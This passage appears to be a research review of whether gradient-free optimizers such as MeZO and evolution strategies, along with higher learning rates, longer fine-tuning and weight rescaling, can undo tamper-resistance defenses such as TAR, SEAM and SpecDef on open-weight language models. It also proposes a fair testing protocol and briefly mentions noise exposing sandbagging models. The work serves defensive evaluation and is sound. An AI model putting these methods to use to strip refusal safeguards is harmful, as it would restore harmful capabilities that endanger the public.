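When the two goals' gradients have a cosine of −0.9, about two of 30 random copies in ES would improve both goals, but only by tiny amounts. With eight billion weights, a random step typically lowers a loss by about one ninety-thousandth as much as an equally long step down the gradient. An attacker with backpropagation can compute both gradients and step along a compromise direction, which lowers each loss by 22 percent as much as an equally long step down that loss's own gradient.

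ES with a penalty for lost ability follows much the same path. For small perturbations, its average update points along the gradient of the combined score, which backpropagation computes without the noise. At larger perturbations, curvature makes most perturbed copies worse on both goals, and the percentages in the table no longer apply.

Even when the two gradients have a cosine of −1 at the starting point, training can still end with both losses low. Let the attacker's loss be $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$ and the benign loss $\tfrac12\big(a(1-c)+0.5\big)^2$. At $a=c=0$, the gradients are $(-1,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$, which are exactly opposed, and to first order $c$ affects neither loss. Minimizing only the attacker's loss moves $a$ to 1 and raises the benign loss from 0.125 to 1.125. Gradient descent on the sum of the two losses, with a learning rate of 0.5, first raises the benign loss to 0.28. But once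 $a$ has moved, changing $c$ lowers the benign loss, and after 12 steps both losses are below 0.001.

If the 0.5 in the benign loss were 1, the two gradients would cancel at the start and gradient descent on the summed loss would not move. Random noise would then help, but one small random perturbation would be enough.

The toy example shows that opposed gradients alone don't rule out an easily reached solution. It can't show that a SEAM model has such a solution, because the example was built to have a solution. SEAM's cosine also constrains only the average gradients over two datasets, which Wang and colleagues drew from 4,000 harmful examples in BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary ones in Alpaca.

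ES may have two advantages here, because it can optimize a test score directly, including one for general ability, and it tends to settle where most slightly altered copies of the model also score well. In a simulated walking task, Lehman and colleagues found that networks trained by ES withstood random weight changes much better than equally good networks trained by a gradient-based method. It isn't clear that either advantage would help much against SEAM. A gradient-based attacker can also try to preserve general ability, by using the ordinary loss on benign text as a penalty, and harmful solutions that keep the model capable might lie in narrow regions, which a search with wide noise tends to miss.

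### Dependence on coordinates

All of these numbers depend on how the model stores its weights. Storing the second weight of the original toy model as $b=10c$ lowered gradient descent's largest stable step size from 2 to 0.02. Under Song and colleagues' formula, the limit for the two-point method drops from 0.5 to about 0.0067, so a defender who rewrites the weight this way affects both methods.

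They respond alike for a general reason. Suppose a function-preserving reparameterization replaces the weights $\theta$ with $A\theta$ for some invertible matrix $A$. Rosati and colleagues show that gradient descent on the new weights acts on the old ones as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta P\,\nabla L(\theta_t),\qquad P=A^{-1}A^{-\top}.$$

If a random search adds random noise of equal variance to every new weight, the noise in the old weights is $\sigma A^{-1}z$, with covariance $\sigma^2P$. $P$ therefore determines how gradient descent stretches its steps and how a random search stretches its perturbations. The two-point method's average update is also $P\nabla L$, apart from the effect of smoothing. SEAM's cosine depends on the coordinates too, because rescaling some of the weights changes the angle between two gradients unless they are parallel or opposed.

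Rosati and colleagues used this dependence in October 2026 to challenge a well-known result about Deep Ignorance. Its developers had released two 6.9-billion-weight versions, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and the filtered version had seemed harder to retrain on hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues rescaled attention weights in both without changing either model's outputs, then fine-tuned every weight on WMDP-bio questions with plain SGD. They averaged accuracy over three runs.

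| Model | Training accuracy after 293 updates (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

Rescaling the filtered model erased the gap in training accuracy, and rescaling the unfiltered one reversed the order. The authors conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for parameterization. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the table supports. On new questions, speeding up the filtered model by rescaling it only narrowed the gap from 14.7 to 6 points, and there were just 100 questions. All the runs also used the same learning rate, so part of the difference might come from that rate suiting some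 versions better than others.

A smaller experiment in the same paper partly addresses that last objection. Rosati and colleagues removed a tiny BERT model's ability to tell two news topics apart, then measured how many updates it took to recover, using the best of three learning rates each time. Rescaling cut recovery from 280 updates to 25, though they made this comparison with one random seed.

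These tests used gradient-based training, but the calculation with $P$ implies that rescaling would also change the results of MeZO or ES. A test showing that a defended model resists random search in one set of coordinates is therefore little evidence that it would resist in another.

Some optimizers largely avoid this dependence. Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predictions, not its weights, so the choice of coordinates makes no difference for small steps. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, adapts the shape of its noise to take small steps in steep directions and large ones in flat directions. The plain ES now common for language models adapts only the center of its noise, not its shape, as Lehman and colleagues point out.

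Full versions of both methods are impractical for a large model. With eight billion weights, the matrix that describes the shape of the noise has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, which CMA-ES would have to estimate from the scores of perturbed copies. Researchers therefore restrict it to far fewer variables. Sarkar and colleagues describe earlier work that used CMA-ES on a language model to adjust only the singular values of small added matrices, after training those matrices with gradients. *Hyper-ES* also searches a low-dimensional space, built from descent directions. Both shortcuts need useful directions to start from, which a gradient-obstructing defense tries to withhold. Rosati and colleagues leave open how well defenses would resist natural gradient descent and other attacks that don't depend on coordinates.

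## What has been tested on safeguarded models

A brief search of research preprints found no test of MeZO, evolution strategies (ES) or selected random perturbations against TAR, SEAM, SpecDef or any similar defense. But researchers have re-tested many defenses with ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning, and most failed once the attacker chose a better learning rate or trained longer. Gradient-free search could therefore help an attacker much only against the few that held up.

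### The nearest evidence

The threat models for these defenses don't rule out gradient-free attacks. In *Self-Destructive Language Model*, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can choose the optimizer as well as the learning rate. Tamirisa and colleagues limit only the attacker's computation. The closest anyone has come to testing SEAM against a gradient-free attack is adding noise to true gradients.

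*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) covers a wider range of attacks. The researchers trained eight models with each of eight unlearning methods, including RepNoise and TAR, and tried 11 attacks on them. One attack searches over prompts without gradients, but it does not change the weights. Of the four attacks that change the weights, three are forms of fine-tuning and one is pruning, which deletes some of the weights. Every model scored at least 36 percent on WMDP-bio after the attack that was most effective against it, while random guessing would score 25 percent.

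Random weight noise has been partly tested, on a model with ordinary safety training. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. The table averages their three measures of compliance, two from classifiers and one from a check for refusal phrases.

| Weight noise | Harmful requests answered (%) | Average accuracy on 11 general tasks (%) |
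|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 67.8 |
| Low | 14.0 | 64.9 |
| Medium | 17.6 | 62.3 |
| High | 22.4 | 59.9 |

The highest noise level doubled compliance but lowered the model's general accuracy by 12 percent, more than the 10 percent that *TamperBench* allows on its own test. At the medium level, which stays within 10 percent, the model still refused most requests. Fine-tuning increases compliance far more. But Liu and colleagues were studying accidental damage, so they didn't score many noisy copies and keep the most harmful one, as an attacker would. Adding noise has also revealed hidden abilities in sandbagging models, and in both cases it weakened a behavior that training had added late.

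### What a higher learning rate does

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise and TAR. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi's team overturned the original conclusions by repeating the attacks with other random seeds, or by changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data. None of these changes involves a new kind of optimizer. Developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite.

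The SpecDef paper contains the clearest demonstration that the learning rate matters. Rosati and colleagues retrained ten earlier defenses on biosecurity questions, with three runs at each learning rate and a limit of about 510 steps. The table shows the average number of steps five of their models needed to pass 60 percent on WMDP-bio.

| Model | Starting accuracy (%) | Lowest learning rate | Five times higher | Thirty times higher |
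|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | Not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate would conclude that TAR works almost perfectly. At the highest rate, the nine defenses tested across the full range took between 20 and 66 steps on average. Deep Ignorance, which Rosati and colleagues tested only at higher rates, took 126. Some of the remaining delay comes from the defended models starting much further from 60 percent than the undefended model, rather than from resistance.

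These results leave little for gradient-free search to improve on. At the highest learning rate, TAR multiplies the number of steps by six or seven, whereas MeZO needed about 40 times as much computation as Adam on undefended OPT models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and models differ, but raising the learning rate doesn't increase the computation per step. Rosati and colleagues also found that optimizers that adapt to curvature undid the earlier defenses very easily.

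SpecDef withstood every optimizer that Rosati and colleagues tried when its multiplier was high enough, but it failed against an attacker who first rewrites the model. They tested this attack on a language model with 360 million weights, with SpecDef applied to every layer. Undoing the strongest version of SpecDef raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An expert attacker would probably prefer this threefold slowdown to a gradient-free search that takes dozens of times as much computation, unless memory was very short.

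### Tuning the whole attack

*TamperBench* greatly reduces the role of luck in such comparisons by tuning each attack separately for each model. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, usually with 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that didn't exceed their limit on capability loss. Eight attacks fine-tune the weights and the ninth perturbs internal representations, so none is a zeroth-order search over weights.

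At least one attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defenses. TAR did best, lowering the highest harmfulness score under attack by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But TAR also lowered the MMLU-Pro score from about 45 to about 18 percent before any attack. Answers in the wrong format accounted for eight points of that loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

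Hossain and colleagues then built seven defenses themselves and applied each to three models. Booster, SDD and two others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9 percent, yet attacks still raised average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

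Defenses did better against a deliberately weakened attack that used few steps and little harmful data. After the researchers tuned Booster against that attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of the two defenses they tuned still ended at 0.82 or higher. A weak gradient-free search can also make a defense look good, so a failed MeZO attack with one step size and a small budget would be very little evidence that the defense works.

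### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning a defended model. They applied six defenses to four chat models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along each run and compared the results with the same attack on the undefended model.

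All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one with 0.528. Most defenses only delayed the attack, often not by much, since harmfulness usually began to rise over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

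The count of 72 hides large differences, as these runs at the highest learning rate show:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release (%) | General ability at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 45.1 | 53.7 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 57.4 | 50.1 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Not given | 0.241 | 45.5 | 25.5 |
| VAA, Zephyr | At most 0.069 | At most 0.069 | 42.5 | 37.8 |

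The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, making the model both more harmful and more capable. Attacking CTRAP reduced the model's general ability by about 13 percent, which would exceed a 10 percent limit. With VAA on Qwen3, the loss was far larger, and the resulting model did about as well as guessing. VAA also kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 at every learning rate, but the defense itself had already greatly reduced Zephyr's general ability from the undefended model's 66.4 percent.

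Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the exceptions could partly reflect chance. All the attacks used AdamW to train small added matrices on one dataset. The researchers used the same general-ability questions to choose the settings for four of the defenses. They didn't test TAR, SEAM, RepNoise or SpecDef. One of the six defenses they tested was designed to remove biosecurity knowledge and had to be adapted to preserve refusals.

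A newer defense is a direct response to attackers who train for longer. PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates a long attack and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the model on

$$\alpha\,L_{\rm safe}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\rm safe}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\rm safe}$ is the loss on safe answers. The model therefore has to behave safely both at the released weights and after the recorded change. Reusing the same $\delta$ for several updates makes long simulated attacks affordable.

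In the developers' own tests, the PATCHER model answered 18.2 percent of one set of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on BeaverTails, compared with 56.0 percent for ordinary safety training and 91.2 percent for TAR. With a different harmful dataset, the figures were 71.4, 76.1 and 97.0 percent, so most of PATCHER's advantage disappeared. PATCHER's simulated attacks follow gradients, whereas ES moves the weights much further and mostly in irrelevant directions. Nobody has tested whether protection near $\theta+\delta$ extends that far.

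### Another meaning of "gradient-free"

Some papers use "gradient-free" for attacks unrelated to zeroth-order optimization. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, use it for prompting tricks and direct edits to the weights. They found that these attacks often bypass SEAM and, less often, TAR. Their main results for direct edits use the best of up to 96 settings per prompt, which involves some trial and error, but loss values don't guide it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* uses a clearer term, "training-free".

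These attacks work when a model still has the harmful knowledge but refuses to use it. They can show that a defense leaves this knowledge accessible, but not that the defense makes gradients misleading, because they don't attempt to minimize the harmful loss, with or without gradients.

### Zeroth-order training as a defense

Defenders have used zeroth-order methods more than attackers have. They aim to build safeguards that survive small changes to the weights, such as those from quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory.

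A toy example shows why a noisy optimizer might help. Suppose a safety loss depends on one weight and has two minima with zero loss, one with a curvature of 100 and the other with a curvature of 1. Gradient descent stays at whichever minimum it reaches. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.5 at the sharp minimum and by 0.005 at the flat one. The two-point method follows the gradient of this average loss, so it tends to move toward flatter regions.

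Liu and colleagues measure the sensitivity of a model to noise by

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[f(\theta+\rho v)\big]-f(\theta),$$

where $f$ is the safety loss, $v$ is Gaussian noise and $\rho$ sets its size. They prove that if ordinary training has already brought the gradient of $f$ to zero, one small enough zeroth-order step lowers this quantity on average. Zeroth-order training is too slow to teach the safeguard in the first place, so they use it only at the end.

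Llama-3-8B-Instruct first received 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a short zeroth-order refinement of the layers most sensitive to noise and rounding. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered, again averaged over the three measures.

| Change to the model | Original model (%) | After ordinary safety training (%) | After zeroth-order refinement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
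| None | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 4-bit weights | 20.7 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 34.7 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| High weight noise | 22.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| High activation noise | 31.5 | 24.5 | 22.3 |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement. The zeroth-order refinement helped most when both weights and activations had only four bits. Under weight noise it made almost no difference, and one of the three measures got slightly worse. When Liu and colleagues refined all the layers instead of selected ones, none of the measures changed at this noise level. These results fit poorly with the theory, which is specifically about weight noise. But ten zeroth-order steps did better than ten more ordinary ones under all the changes they compared, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. The refinement added 152 seconds to about 19 minutes of training and used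 a third of the memory.

Earlier work applied a similar idea to unlearning. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rank optimizers by how much information they use, from loss values to gradients to curvature. They made models forget the text of Harry Potter books or BBC news articles, then rounded the weights to four bits. Before rounding, all the optimizers they compared had removed about the same amount of text. After rounding, more of the forgotten text came back in models trained with Adam than in those trained with a version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each update. The most text came back in models trained with Sophia, which estimates curvature.

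That comparison supports the use of cruder gradients, but it doesn't include a zeroth-order method. Lang and colleagues report separately that zeroth-order training makes forgetting less precise but harder to undo. They therefore combine it with gradient-based training, and report that this makes forgetting more durable on both copyright and WMDP tests without reducing how much the model forgets. Their definition of tampering includes briefly fine-tuning the model on the forgotten material. Liu and colleagues' main experiments cover only noise and quantization.

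Tolerating noise on average is also a weaker property than resisting search. If one perturbed copy in 1,000 is harmful and capable, the average barely changes, but an attacker who samples 3,000 copies has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. ES can work without such a copy, since it can combine small differences between copies that all still refuse. A defender using these methods against gradient-free attackers would have to measure the most harmful and capable copies that a search can find.

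### Making nearby weights fail

SpecDef takes the opposite approach. The released model works normally, but small changes to some of its weights ruin it. Two numbers are enough to show why. Take a layer that should return its two inputs unchanged, and suppose SpecDef stretches inputs of the form $(1,1)$ a thousandfold. The compensating layer then has to be

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.5005&-0.4995\\-0.4995&0.5005\end{pmatrix}.$$

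$K$ correctly maps $(1000,\,1000)$ to $(1,\,1)$ because the two terms in each row nearly cancel. Rounding the entries of $K$ to two decimal places makes them 0.50 and −0.50, so the terms cancel completely and the output becomes $(0,\,0)$. Rounding an ordinary layer this way would do little harm.

Random perturbation has the same problem. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each entry of $K$ shifts each output by about 1.4, more than the correct value of 1. Without the stretching, the shift would be about 0.0014. An attacker who samples perturbed copies of such a model would mostly find broken ones, unless the perturbations were very small or avoided the altered layers.

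SpecDef also makes legitimate changes fail. Rosati and colleagues report that quantization broke SpecDef models immediately, although they give no figures. People routinely quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware, so this is a serious drawback for an open-weight release. The researchers suggest that future versions could raise curvature only for particular kinds of data, which would allow harmless fine-tuning. This change might not help with quantization, which alters the weights regardless of the data.

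A developer can't fully combine tolerance to noise in the weights with resistance to search. Noise tolerance keeps the safeguard working after quantization, but it also makes the weights easier for a search to explore. Reducing that tolerance hinders the search but makes the model worse for ordinary users.

### Designing a fair test

Researchers could test gradient-free search directly and safely by applying a defense to a harmless skill, such as sorting news stories by topic, and then using the search to try to restore it. Rosati and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a tiny BERT model, but with gradient-based training.

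Their controls are a useful example to follow. Removing the skill lowered accuracy from 91.7 to 53.4 percent, and recovery took 252 updates on average. A copy that had never trained on those topics needed 75, while a randomly initialized network needed more than 1,000. Removal apparently made the skill harder to learn than if the model had never had it. The comparison isn't exact, because the copy that never trained on those topics was also worse at the task that removal was supposed to leave intact.

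A test of masking needs at least two models, one with the defense and one that lacks the skill but has no obstruction. Both should have learned their other skills from the same data in the same order. In another experiment by Rosati and colleagues, a language model with 160 million weights tended to recover a skill faster when it had been trained on that skill later, even though the amount of training was the same.

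Testers would attack each model with gradient-based training and with one or more gradient-free methods. They should compare the methods by total computation, measured for example in forward passes, instead of by number of updates. Every method should get the same computation for tuning, and the gradient-based attack should be tried with a wide range of learning rates. Otherwise, a search could beat the gradient-based attack only because that attack's learning rate was too low. Against TAR, for example, any successful search would have beaten the gradient-based attack with the lowest learning rate.

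Testers should track general ability throughout and count a recovery only if general ability stays within a fixed limit. The final score should use new questions, to screen out copies that did well by luck. Several seeds are essential, both for running the attacks and for building the defense. In the SpecDef sweep, for example, one unlearning method took 223 steps on average at the second-lowest learning rate, with a standard deviation of 248. Given Rosati and colleagues' work on rescaling, testers should also report how the released model stores its weights and, ideally, repeat the attacks after rescaling them.

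Suppose gradient-based training takes 3,000 units of computation to restore the skill in the control model, and MeZO takes 120,000, or 40 times as many. The table gives invented results for the defended model and what each would suggest.

| Gradient-based cost | Gradient-free cost | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 150,000 | Strong evidence of masking |
| 300,000 | 1,000,000 | Inconclusive |
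| 300,000 | 12,000,000 | Real slowdown, with no sign of masking |
| 5,000 | 200,000 | Weak defense, with little obstruction to bypass |

In the first case, the gradient-free attack outperforms the gradient-based one, which is the standard warning sign in work on adversarial examples. Testers should then try to repair the gradient-based attack by checking the computed gradient against a finite difference and by trying a higher learning rate or a single random perturbation. If one of these repairs works, the gradient-free search no longer has an advantage.

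In the second case, the drop in the ratio from 40 to about three may mean that the defense obstructs gradients more than it obstructs search. Extreme curvature can also produce this drop without any masking, as it did in the quadratic example with 1,001 directions. A smaller ratio is therefore only a reason to investigate further, for instance by measuring curvature along the path of each attack.

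If neither attack restores the skill in the defended model, interpreting the result depends on the control. If the gradient-free method also fails on the control, the search was too weak for the task, and the test provides no evidence about the defense. MeZO struggles with unfamiliar tasks, so researchers should choose a skill that it can recover in an undefended model. If the gradient-free method succeeds on the control but not on the defended model, the defense has resisted that search up to the budget tested, though a larger budget could still change the result.

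Random perturbation without updates tests whether working solutions lie close to the released weights. They do if one of a few hundred perturbed copies has the skill and keeps its general ability, regardless of the gradient there. If thousands of copies turn up nothing, working solutions may still exist further away, where ES or gradient-based training could reach them.

The most informative defenses to test would be those that gradient-based attacks have struggled with: SpecDef with a high multiplier, SEAM, and whatever made VAA withstand attacks on Zephyr. But a result on news topics wouldn't establish how refusals behave, because refusal training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place.
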